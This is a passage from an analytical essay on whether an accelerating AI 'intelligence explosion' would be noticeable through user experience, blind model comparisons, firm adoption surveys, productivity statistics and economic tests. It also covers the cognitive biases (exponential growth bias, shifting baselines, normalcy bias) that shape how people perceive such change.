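OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) measures use in reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that a model generates while working out an answer. Among Plus subscribers, who all pay the same price, a heavy user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many, not counting Codex or other programming tools. Among monthly users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, 14 percent had never used reasoning.

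heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* criticises the company for treating more reasoning as more productivity, and points out that heavier use would mainly benefit OpenAI. Both points are fair. A person who needs a quick translation gains nothing from a model that thinks for a minute. But the criticism leaves the usage gap standing.

### Everyday requests

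Suppose a user does have the best model, with the best settings. Whether she notices an improvement then depends on what she asks for.

OpenAI illustrated its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol with the example of a user in San Francisco who asks whether she can cycle to the beach after work without getting soaked. Both the old and new versions tell her that she'll probably stay dry, warn her about the wind and suggest a light jacket. The new answer is shorter and gets to the point faster, which is why OpenAI calls it stronger, but users would not infer from it that AI research was speeding up.

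The same announcement reports a much larger improvement on a set of financial, medical and legal questions. In OpenAI's internal test, answers with at least one factual error were 68 percent less common with Sol than with the older model. If that is right, and the older model made an error in one answer out of ten, the new one would make an error in about one out of 31. A user who asked 20 such questions would have a 12 percent chance of getting no errors from the older model and a 52 percent chance with the new one. Getting no errors would be decent evidence of improvement, since it is about four times as likely with the new model. But she would have to check all 20 answers to know there were no errors, and people mostly ask questions whose answers they don't already know.

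Once a model can do everything a person asks of it, that person no longer sees further progress in its work. The January report from OpenAI cites METR's finding that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, doubled about every seven months and had passed 30 minutes. At that rate, AI needs roughly 18 months to get from five-minute tasks to 30-minute ones. If a nurse's hardest request is a letter that would take her five minutes to write, very little of that progress would change her letters, and they would look the same even if the doubling time fell to three months.

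OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* finds that people at work increasingly ask ChatGPT to produce something, such as edited text or code, when they might once have asked it a question. People who hand over longer jobs have a better chance of noticing when the AI gets better at them, but they also have to learn how to instruct it. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), an experiment in which people tried to recreate a target image, those assigned the newer of two image generators wrote prompts 24 percent longer, and the difference grew with each attempt. Their images were 0.19 standard deviations closer to the target. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random user of the newer model, which was a full generation ahead, would have beaten a random user of the older one about 55 percent of the time on this simple task.

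### Blind comparisons

Blind tests can help show whether people can tell a stronger model from a weaker one. After the GPT-5 launch, an anonymous developer built a website that asked visitors to choose between pairs of unlabelled answers, one from GPT-5 without reasoning and one from its predecessor, GPT-4o. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* reports that a slight majority of those who posted their results preferred GPT-5, while a substantial portion favoured GPT-4o. This is weak evidence, because people chose whether to post their results, and someone may prefer a friendlier answer even after noticing that the other is cleverer.

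Arena, a company that ranks AI models, has far more data. Visitors type in a prompt, see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and Arena converts the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Arena's *Studying the Frontier* compares models' December 2025 ratings on general prompts and on the hardest prompts from expert users. On general prompts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460 and xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 1465. On expert prompts, Opus scored 1545 and Grok 1440.

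Under the standard chess rating formula, a model with a 5-point lead wins 51 percent of votes, and one with a 105-point lead wins 65 percent. Voters with everyday questions could barely distinguish two models that experts found clearly unequal. Even the experts preferred the weaker model about a third of the time, so they would have learned very little from one or two comparisons.

Arena picked that pair because it is extreme. The median reasoning model gained 15 points on expert prompts and the median model without reasoning lost 9. That 24-point difference amounts to only about 3 percentage points of the vote. The step from OpenAI's GPT-4 models to its GPT-5 models looked bigger to experts than to the general public, because the GPT-4 models did worse with experts than with the public and the GPT-5 models did better. In contrast, xAI's newest model did worse with experts than its older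 ones.

Wildeford thinks the voters are the problem. He compares typical voters to people who can't tell a $5 wine from a $500 wine, and says "all models are just too good for the typical user's use case". The second explanation fits the Arena data better, because even a discerning voter can't separate two models that both answer the question correctly.

Outside experiments, people see the models' names. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of these names in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. They gave 162 people one of six models, ranging in one family from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. Participants first saw a page that described their model correctly, as a stronger model or as a weaker one. They then used the model to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

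The quality of the finished work depended on the real model, not the description. Participants who thought they had a stronger model than they really did gave it higher ratings at first, and the gap narrowed with use but never closed. How much people changed their minds depended on whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt using it, and had no detectable relation to the quality of their work.

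So the nurse could draw no conclusion from a new model's measurably better letters, or could be impressed by the launch even if the letters were no better than before. The experiment is a limited test of this because each participant used only one model, and so could not compare models, and did only three short tasks. The narrowing gap also shows that participants did learn something about the real model. A person who used two models for months on the same work might be better at judging the difference.

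### Firms

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to an OpenAI count cited by The Free Press Journal. American firms appear to be adopting AI far more slowly. The share of firms using it rose from about 18 percent in November 2025 to about 22 percent in July 2026, according to Census Bureau figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026.

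One of the two numbers covers people worldwide, including those who use AI for personal tasks such as finding a recipe, while the other covers only businesses in one country. The business figure also relies on survey respondents who may not know how their staff use AI. In MH&L's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, 19 percent of workers at small American businesses said that adoption had come mostly from employees trying tools on their own, and only 11 percent said that the organisation had led it.

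Small changes to a survey question can noticeably change measured AI adoption. The Census Bureau used to ask whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks. According to Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, the share of firms that had, weighted by employment, was about 11 percent in late 2025 and had just fallen. The Bureau then asked about use in any business function. Most of the difference between the 11 percent and the 22 percent later measured with the new question comes from the change in wording, so it doesn't show that adoption doubled in under a year.

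Researchers from four countries surveyed executives at about 6,000 firms between November 2025 and January 2026. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない?* (2026) reports that 78 percent of the American firms in that survey used some kind of AI. Estimates of the share of American firms using AI that winter were therefore either 18 or 78 percent, depending on the survey, its respondents and its questions. Even the most comparable figures, which rose from 18 to 22 percent on one unchanged question, cover only two dates, too few to show whether adoption sped up or slowed down.

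Use is also shallow. The executives in that survey used AI for an average of about an hour and a half a week, and 28 percent never used it. In August 2026 Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its programme for small businesses and found that 86 percent used AI, but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). Of the users, 18 percent had AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, and 73 percent used free tools or spent less than $100 a month (The Tribune, *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses*, 2026). People who signed up for a business course are probably keener than average, but most of them were still using the versions of AI in which the latest gains show least.

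Adoption can stay flat while capability rises. Mint cites a survey by Alex Bick and colleagues in which 12.1 percent of working-age Americans used generative AI every day at work in August 2024 and 12.6 percent did a year later. Reasoning models and coding agents both arrived in those twelve months, but someone who followed only adoption would have seen little change.

### "AI as normal technology"

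The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think new technology usually takes effect slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish four processes that people tend to confuse. Invention produces better AI methods, innovation turns them into products, adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of that use through society. Each process has its own limits on speed, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect large economic effects to take decades.

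Safety concerns limit how quickly organisations adopt AI. Epic, a company that makes software for hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Hospitals that have been through this will be slow to trust the next tool, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they should be. Adoption is also limited because organisations rely on knowledge that nobody has written down, and each has to learn separately how to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that software spreads faster than machines once did, because making a product available to everyone overnight doesn't change people's habits. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up between 0.5 and 3.5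 percent of working hours.

This account fits the economy up to 2026 well, but it doesn't follow that an intelligence explosion would start slowly. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay doesn't depend on a slow start, because its argument about impact is meant to hold even if progress in AI methods becomes arbitrarily fast.

AI research can speed up without this diffusion. The company that builds a model is also its first user. It doesn't need permission from an outside organisation such as a hospital, its staff understand the tool, and a failed experiment wastes computing time. In Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, improved in hours. Self-driving cars also improve through repeated trials, but they took two decades because each round put people at risk. AI research falls between these examples because code is quick to test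 but large training runs are slow.

The events of 2026 fit this reply. In the spring, Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI researchers had become about 1.6 times as productive. Because research also needs computing power, he thought this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, too little for an intelligence explosion. By the autumn, METR judged that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. The two estimates use different methods, so the increase between them is uncertain. But any acceleration happened while the share of American firms using AI rose by only a few percentage points.

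Adoption affects the research loop indirectly, because revenue from customers helps fund the research. Mint cites a JPMorgan Chase estimate that AI companies would need about $650 billion in annual revenue to justify planned infrastructure spending, compared with about $50 billion at the end of 2025. If firms stopped buying AI products, investors might stop funding the chips, and research would slow. Slow adoption is therefore some evidence that an intelligence explosion would not last, but very little evidence that one has not begun.

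### The electric motor and the productivity J-curve

Powerful technologies have failed to show up in economic statistics before. Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity figures. The economic historian Paul David responded in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) by pointing to the history of electric power.

Thomas Edison opened his first central generating stations in the early 1880s. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share did not reach half until about 1920. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, which drove each machine by a belt. The machines had to stand where the shaft could reach them, often on several floors, and they all ran whenever the engine did. At first, owners who bought an electric motor used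 it to turn the same shaft and saved little.

The large gains came when factory owners gave each machine its own electric motor. They could then build on one floor, arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. This required new buildings, new wiring and workers with different skills, and owners were reluctant to tear down steam-powered factories that still made money. Productivity growth in American manufacturing surged only in the 1920s. David found that the spread of electric motors could account statistically for about half of the increase.

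An observer in 1900 who judged electricity by factory productivity would have been disappointed, even though the machinery was steadily improving. AI might spread faster because nobody has to rebuild a factory to install it. A capable enough AI could also do some of the reorganising, which is the main reason to doubt that the forty-year delay will recur. The surveys from 2025 and 2026 show few signs of AI doing this so far.

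Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned David's observation into a general theory in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). When a firm adopts a new technology, it spends time on training and redesign. Statisticians count that time as an input but don't count the resulting improvements as output, so measured productivity falls. Later the redesigned firm produces more, and measured productivity rises faster than actual productivity, giving the graph its J shape.

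A hypothetical firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year. In the first year, ten of them stop producing and redesign the firm's work around AI, so measured output falls to 90 units and productivity falls by 10 percent. In the second year, all 100 employees produce 1.2 units each, for a total of 120. The statistics show a rise of 33 percent in one year, although each worker produces only 20 percent more than before the redesign.

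The J-curve makes official productivity figures hard to interpret, and an intelligence explosion could start whether they are weak or surging. Weak productivity is expected early on, so it is poor evidence that AI has stalled. In the survey of 6,000 firms, 89 percent of executives said that AI had made no difference to productivity between 2023 and 2025, and 60 percent expected it to make none in the following three years. A sudden surge would also be ambiguous, because it could come from firms that had finally worked out how to use the models of 2024.

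### Software and young workers

AI's effects should appear first in software, because programmers adopted AI early and can release a product without building anything physical. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), whose study MIT Sloan described in September, traced these effects from programmers' work to the finished product. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent, but software releases rose by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match.

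Writing code is only one step in making software. Someone still has to decide what to build, review and test the code, and find people who want the product, and these steps limit total output. The extra code may also be less valuable than the existing code. The same cautions apply to Anthropic's count of merged code. The finding means that AI could nearly triple programmers' activity while members of the public saw little change in the number or quality of the apps on their phones.

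The labour market may offer a more worrying early sign. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used a large payroll company's records to compare workers in jobs where AI can do much of the work, such as programming and customer service, with workers in other jobs. From late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to the others, while employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady. In their August 2026 update, the gap was 19 percent.

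Economists disagree about what caused the gap. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, and technology firms that had hired too many people during the pandemic cut back, which would have hit young programmers hardest even without AI. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues reply that the gap remains when they compare workers within the same firm. In 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of occupations across the American workforce had not changed much faster since ChatGPT's release than it had when computers and the internet arrived. The two results are compatible, since young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, and the August update says that there has been no widespread displacement. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84 percent of small businesses using AI reported no change in staff.

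If AI is the cause, the gap shows that AI is useful enough for firms to hire fewer beginners. A growing gap might only mean that more firms have started using existing models. These figures matter to young jobseekers, but they are very weak evidence of whether AI is speeding up its own development.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus worked out how an intelligence explosion would show up in the national accounts. He uses "singularity" to mean a point after which economic growth accelerates sharply because of computing and AI. As the economy approaches that point, productivity growth should rise. Capital, meaning machines, buildings and software, should grow faster than output and take a rising share of national income. Computers and software should make up a rising share of capital.

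Most of his tests came out negative. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were moving in the predicted direction, but so slowly that they would take about a century to reach the predicted levels. His data end before the current wave of AI, so the results don't cover 2026. The tests are still useful, though they would respond late because of the mathematics behind them.

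What matters most in Nordhaus's model is how easily AI can replace other inputs, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard production function with two inputs, AI and human labour, the ratio of their incomes follows the ratio of their quantities:

income of AI ÷ income of labour ∝ (quantity of AI ÷ quantity of labour)^((σ − 1)/σ)

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between AI and human work, is below 1, AI's share of income falls as AI becomes more plentiful, because the scarce human work becomes more valuable. In that case there is no singularity, however good the AI is. If σ is above 1, AI's share rises, but more slowly than its quantity. With σ = 2, the ratio of AI income to human income grows with the square root of the quantity of AI, so a hundredfold increase in AI raises the ratio tenfold.

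Suppose that, on both growth paths from the simple model of an intelligence explosion, AI earns 1 percent of national income at the start, σ is 2, and the quantity of AI work rises in step with capability while human labour stays constant. After 18 months, AI's share would be 1.8 percent on the explosive path and 1.7 percent on the path of steady growth, a difference too small for any statistical office to detect. After three years, the shares would be about 8 percent and 3 percent, and economists could see the gap once the figures were published. By then, AI on the explosive path would be 68 times as capable as at the start. This calculation also assumes that firms use every new capability immediately. If they took longer, the gap would appear even later.

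## How individuals judge gradual and accelerating change

An intelligence explosion would show up late in national statistics, so people who noticed it early would have to judge from the AI they use and what they read. People make predictable mistakes when they judge change. They underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage, which psychologists call exponential growth bias. Their idea of what is normal moves with recent experience, so they may not notice a large change made up of small steps, an effect known as a shifting baseline. They also tend at first to interpret warnings as compatible with life going on as usual, which disaster researchers call normalcy bias. Most of the evidence comes from epidemics, weather, floods and fires, and applies to AI only by analogy.

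### Exponential growth bias

The psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the best-known experiment, *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, in 1975. They showed people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to estimate it five years later. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index would reach about 22,000 if it kept growing at that rate. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90 percent of participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two thirds gave less than a tenth of it, or under about 2,200. Someone who added the last yearly increase, 93, for each of the next five years would have answered 613.

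Wagenaar and Sagaria found that a short formula described the answers well. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), restate it. If a quantity really grows by a factor of e^b each year, people extrapolate as if the yearly factor were

α × e^(βb)

Here b is the true growth rate, β is the fraction of it that people take into account, and α is a fixed adjustment that doesn't depend on the growth rate and is usually close to 1. For most people, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the pollution example b is 1, so the true yearly factor is 2.72. A person with α = 1 and β = 0.20 would use a factor of 1.22 and forecast about 400. With a graph, and so a β of 0.04, the same person would forecast about 180, hardly more than the last value shown.

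Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 experiment seriously flawed and says researchers have carried its errors forward for decades. He also sees it as a reminder that even experienced researchers can underestimate exponential dynamics. The exact percentages from 1975 therefore deserve little weight. But the general finding is much more reliable, because later experimenters found the same underestimation using different numbers, graphs and questions.

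A low forecast can also be sensible. People know from experience that epidemics and animal populations grow exponentially for a while and then level off. The answer of 22,000 is correct only if nothing interrupts the growth. Similarly, someone who expects AI progress to slow because chips or money will run short may be wrong about that without having misunderstood exponential growth.

### Doubling times, graphs and reversed series

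The way growth is described makes a large difference to how people judge it. In *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), Schonger and Sele asked people how far a disease would spread in 30 days, starting from 974 cases. They gave one group the daily growth rate and the other the equivalent doubling time. They also asked how many cases a country would avoid by slowing the disease from a faster growth rate to a slower one.

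| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, given growth rates | Median answer, given doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow spread (9% a day, or doubling in 8 days) | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Fast spread (26% a day, or doubling in 3 days) | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing from fast to slow | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

For the fast disease, 90 percent of people who saw growth rates answered too low, compared with 67 percent of those who saw doubling times. Doubling times are easier because people can count the doublings. If cases double every three days, they double ten times in thirty days, which multiplies them by 1,024.

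The last row of the table matters most for recognising an intelligence explosion, because participants did worst when estimating the effect of a change in the growth rate. Even with doubling times, 87 percent underestimated the effect, and the median answer was about a twelfth of the correct one.

METR reports growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete as a doubling time, which these results suggest is the better format. At one doubling every seven months, task length grows about 35-fold in three years. If the doubling time halved, task length would grow about 1,250-fold over the same period, because halving the doubling time squares the total growth. Someone who heard only that progress was "twice as fast" could easily imagine a 70-fold increase.

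More data doesn't necessarily help people extrapolate exponential growth. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, traced the mistakes to how people estimate a series' growth rate, not to how they then continue the series. Someone who has followed AI news for years may therefore be no better at extrapolating AI progress than someone who has seen a few well-chosen figures.

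Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. Participants extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential curves when the points were noisy. Measurements of AI are usually noisy too, since each model does better on some tests than on others.

Readers without practice can misjudge exponential growth on both linear and logarithmic graphs. A logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, turns steady exponential growth into a straight line, so an acceleration shows up as an upward bend. METR uses this scale for its graph of task lengths. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), an experiment with 122 participants during the COVID-19 pandemic, people underestimated growth most on linear scales and were much more accurate on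 logarithmic ones. But *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023) found that people often misread the marks on a logarithmic axis and overestimated future growth. With a linear axis, they answered about 90 percent of the simple questions about the graph correctly, but about 40 percent of participants chose wrongly when they had to compare how two curves would grow.

Timmers and Wagenaar tried presenting growth as decline. Population growth, for instance, can be shown as a fall in the amount of land per person. They gave 35 students in Utrecht falling series such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, where the correct forecast five years on is 3, and allowed 30 seconds for each. About a quarter of the students now answered correctly, and the median student took account of more than half of the growth rate instead of a fifth. This is probably because most of the change has already happened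 in the numbers shown, so the correct answer is close to the last of them.

For AI, the equivalent would be the falling price of a fixed level of performance. A reader who can't imagine a model a thousand times cheaper to run may find it easier to picture a bill falling from $1,000 to $1. None of these experiments used AI prices, so the benefit is only a reasonable guess.

### Correcting the bias during the pandemic

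The strongest evidence that a simple explanation can help comes from three online studies with American participants in March 2020, when reported coronavirus cases in the United States were doubling every three days (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020, *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*).

The first study asked people to estimate the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their average estimates rose in nearly a straight line and understated the true growth by 45.7 percent, because they were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. If people remember older chatbots as better than they were, they will underestimate AI progress in the same way, even if they judge today's models correctly.

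In the second study, half of the participants first read three sentences telling them that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates curved upwards more than the other participants' did but still fell short of the true figures. They also supported social distancing more strongly.

All participants in the third study saw the current number of cases and the doubling time, then forecast the number 15 days ahead. Some made that forecast directly. Others estimated the number for every third day along the way, which turned the task into five doublings in a row. Their final forecasts were 173 percent higher than those of the first group.

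This is encouraging, because anyone can go through a forecast one doubling at a time. Lammers and colleagues note that earlier attempts to correct the bias had mostly failed, and suggest that theirs worked because the epidemic was frightening and constantly in the news. For most people, an index of AI capability is neither frightening nor constantly in the news. The studies also measured support for a policy just after the explanation, and did not test whether anyone remembered the explanation a month later or acted on it.

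People also fail to notice that they need help estimating exponential growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth: Are People Aware of Their Errors?*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer found that participants who were paid according to their results greatly overestimated their own accuracy. A calculator can prevent arithmetic errors, but it can't correct a calculation that someone has set up wrongly.

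Exponential growth bias could make people miss an intelligence explosion, but it could also make them see one too early. Suppose a user expects AI to improve by the same amount every year, and its capability has just risen from 1 to 2, so she expects 3 next year. Capability would instead reach 4 with steady exponential growth, or 5.8 on the explosive path of the simple growth model, and either would surprise her. If growth is steady, she then expects 6 the following year and gets 8, so she is surprised again even though the growth rate has not changed.

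### Shifting baselines

The biologist Daniel Pauly described a different mistake in *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries* (1995). He noticed that each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured later losses from there, so nobody accounted for the whole decline.

Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested the idea in *Rapidly Shifting Environmental Baselines Among Fishers of the Gulf of California* (2005) by interviewing 108 fishers from three generations. The old fishers named five times as many depleted species as the young ones did. The young fishers named fewer because they had never seen the fish, not because they had forgotten them. Something similar will be true of a student who starts university in 2026 after having a chatbot for most of secondary school.

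Baselines also shift within one person's life, and much faster. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly Declining Remarkability of Temperature Anomalies May Obscure Public Perception of Climate Change*, matched more than two billion Twitter posts with weekly temperatures in counties across the continental United States. Unusual temperatures drew comment when they were new to a place, but soon stopped doing so when they recurred over several years. People seemed to judge the weather mainly against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier.

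The posts also showed Moore and colleagues that people still disliked extreme heat and cold after they had stopped writing about the weather. Extreme temperatures continued to make the tone of their posts more negative, so they had not simply got used to the conditions.

A moving baseline can hide a trend. Suppose a town warms by 0.05°C a year and its residents always compare the weather with five years ago. They will notice a difference of 0.25°C in the tenth year and the same 0.25°C in the fortieth, when the town is 2°C warmer than at the start. Moore and colleagues found a similar effect in climate projections, where unusual warmth measured against a moving baseline stays hard to distinguish from zero for the rest of the century.

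Twitter posts measure what people find worth mentioning, which isn't the same as what they believe. Someone can stop tweeting about hot summers and still tell a pollster that summers have become hotter. The people who posted were also not representative of the country's population.

The two-to-eight-year figure can't carry over directly to AI. In late 2026, a five-year baseline would predate ChatGPT, and people using it would be amazed by AI every day. If today's chatbots feel ordinary, people must be using a much shorter baseline, perhaps the previous model or the last few months. This is speculation, because Moore and colleagues studied only the weather.

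People who compare AI only with a recent version can miss how far it has come, but they may still notice that its progress is accelerating. On the steady path of the simple growth model, a user who compares AI with its version from six months earlier always sees a gain of 41 percent. On the explosive path, she sees gains of 37, 46, 59 and 83 percent over the first two years. She could notice the acceleration if she remembered how big the previous gain had felt, but that is hard to remember. A better method is to save a few questions with AI's answers and ask them again later.

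### The frog, and what yes-or-no data changes

Writers on gradual change like to tell a biologically false story about a frog that jumps out of boiling water but stays in a slowly heated pan until it dies. The zoologist Victor Hutchison, who studied how amphibians tolerate heat, explained that a frog becomes more and more active as the water warms and will jump out if it can. A frog dropped into boiling water would probably die or suffer severe burns before it could escape. In an 1869 experiment, the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that a frog whose brain he had removed stayed in slowly heated water, while an intact frog tried to get out.

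The best experiments on whether the story holds for people concern how information is presented on a page. In *Binary Climate Data Visuals Amplify Perceived Impact of Climate Change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) showed people the same warming trend in two forms. Some saw winter temperatures, which rose gradually over the years with a lot of variation. Others saw whether a lake had frozen each winter. In the main experiments, with 799 participants, the lake group rated the impact of climate change 0.40 standard deviations higher on average. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no effect.

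Follow-up experiments with 398 people suggest why. Participants who saw the lake data tended to perceive a sudden break, after which the lake rarely froze, even though the underlying trend was gradual. Liu and colleagues call this an illusion, but they recommend yes-or-no data for explaining climate change because it makes people take a real trend seriously without changing the facts.

The illusion can both help and mislead someone trying to detect an intelligence explosion. AI news is often about yes-or-no results, such as a model passing a professional exam or solving a problem that no earlier model could. If models' scores rise steadily from 40 to 60 percent and the pass mark is 50, the public learns that AI has gone from failing to passing. More people will notice the progress, but some will infer a leap that didn't happen. Continuous scores show the rate of progress to people who study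 them but make little impression on anyone else. The experiments used climate data, but the illusion comes from the form of the data, so there is a fair chance that it applies to AI scores too.

### The moving standard for intelligence

People have repeatedly stopped regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine could do it. In about 1970, the computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. If the standard keeps moving, people will soon find each new achievement unremarkable, just as they get used to warm winters.

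Douglas Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent and able to do more than play chess. By the time IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter no longer believed that chess required thought, as he told the *New York Times*. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Kasparov in a full match the following year.

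Hofstadter was right to move the standard. He had believed that only a general intelligence could play chess that well, and the machine's success showed that this was false. Dropping a test is a mistake only if the machine's success gives no reason to think the test was bad.

Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years, machines would do so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of telling them apart after five minutes.

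In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, ran the test with university students and people recruited online. Each interrogator held two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular humanlike character, interrogators judged it to be the human 73 percent of the time, so they identified the real person in only 27 percent of cases, far below Turing's 70 percent. With the same instructions, Meta's Llama 3.1 was judged to be the human 56 percent of the time.

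GPT-4.5 passed for human 73 percent of the time with the instructions, but only 36 percent without them. The interrogators also picked ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that mostly turns the user's words into questions, 23 percent of the time. Some of them were evidently guessing or misled by very little. But if they had all guessed throughout, they would have picked each machine about half of the time, so the 73 percent result means that GPT-4.5 actively persuaded people.

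Computer scientists had discussed this milestone for 75 years, but the reaction was restrained. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, argued that passing hardly mattered because the test shows how easily people are fooled. Jones also declined to conclude that the models were intelligent and described the result as one piece of evidence among many.

Marcus's objection is older than the machines that passed the Turing test, so this reaction is not necessarily due to a shifting baseline. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford published *Turing Test Considered Harmful* in 1995, when no program came close to passing. People who rejected the test then and ignored the result in 2025 did not change their standard. The baseline shifted for people who accepted the test while machines failed it and lost interest once one passed. Jones and Bergen measured whether interrogators could recognise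 a machine, so their study does not show how many people did this. To find out, researchers would have to ask people what would impress them, then ask the same people again after it had happened.

Arguments about whether AI is "really" intelligent concern the level it has reached, not how fast it is improving. A fixed test with dated results is useful for tracking AI even if passing it proves nothing about the mind. GPT-4.5, for example, passed a Turing test in 2025, which ELIZA couldn't do. Once models pass easily, though, the test can no longer measure how quickly they improve.

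### Normalcy bias

Exponential growth bias and shifting baselines distort how people see a trend, while normalcy bias concerns how they respond to warnings. Disaster researchers observed normalcy bias long before they agreed on a name for it. In June 1965, a flood forced thousands of families in Denver from their homes. The sociologist Thomas Drabek interviewed 278 of them for *Social Processes in Disaster* (1969) and found that their usual first response to a warning was disbelief, wherever the warning came from.

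Dennis Mileti and Paul O'Brien described a "normalization bias" in *Warnings During Disaster* (1992), a study of the aftershock warnings that followed the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California. People who had come through the earthquake unharmed tended to assume that they would be unharmed by the aftershocks too. Haim Omer and Nahman Alon used the current term, "normalcy bias", in *The Continuity Principle* (1994) and defined it as underestimating how likely or how large a disruption will be. Popular accounts seldom mention its counterpart, "abnormalcy bias", which Omer and Alon defined as underestimating how well people cope once disaster has struck.

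People who disbelieve a warning at first usually go on to check it. In *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (1990), a review of decades of research, Mileti and John Sorensen explain that a person has to hear a warning, understand it, believe it, conclude that it applies to her, and decide what to do. At each stage she is likely to look for confirmation by turning on the television, phoning a relative or asking a neighbour, which researchers call "milling". Other people's calm can mislead her, but checking is a sensible response to a single warning that may be mistaken.

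Field studies have measured how long milling takes. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology interviewed 803 survivors of the World Trade Center by telephone. In the north tower, which the first plane struck, half of the survivors on most floors had started to leave within about three minutes. On the floors just below the impact, this took about five minutes. Before leaving, people collected their belongings, made calls and looked for colleagues. In the south tower, a few minutes before the second plane struck it, a public announcement told people that their building was secure and they could return to their offices. Those who went back were following official advice, so their delay is poor evidence of a bias.

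Delays were longer after the earthquake that struck north-eastern Japan in March 2011. A Japanese government survey of 870 survivors in the three worst-hit prefectures found that 57 percent left for safety as soon as the shaking stopped, 31 percent left after doing something else first, such as fetching relatives or going home, and 11 percent left only when the tsunami was close. The survey may understate the share of people who waited, because it could not include the dead, among whom delay was probably more common.

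After a tornado killed more than 150 people in Joplin, Missouri, in May 2011, the US National Weather Service interviewed residents. Most had not taken shelter at the first siren. They had looked outside, checked the news or waited for another sign. Sirens had sounded many times before without a tornado reaching them, and such false alarms can make it reasonable to seek confirmation before sheltering.

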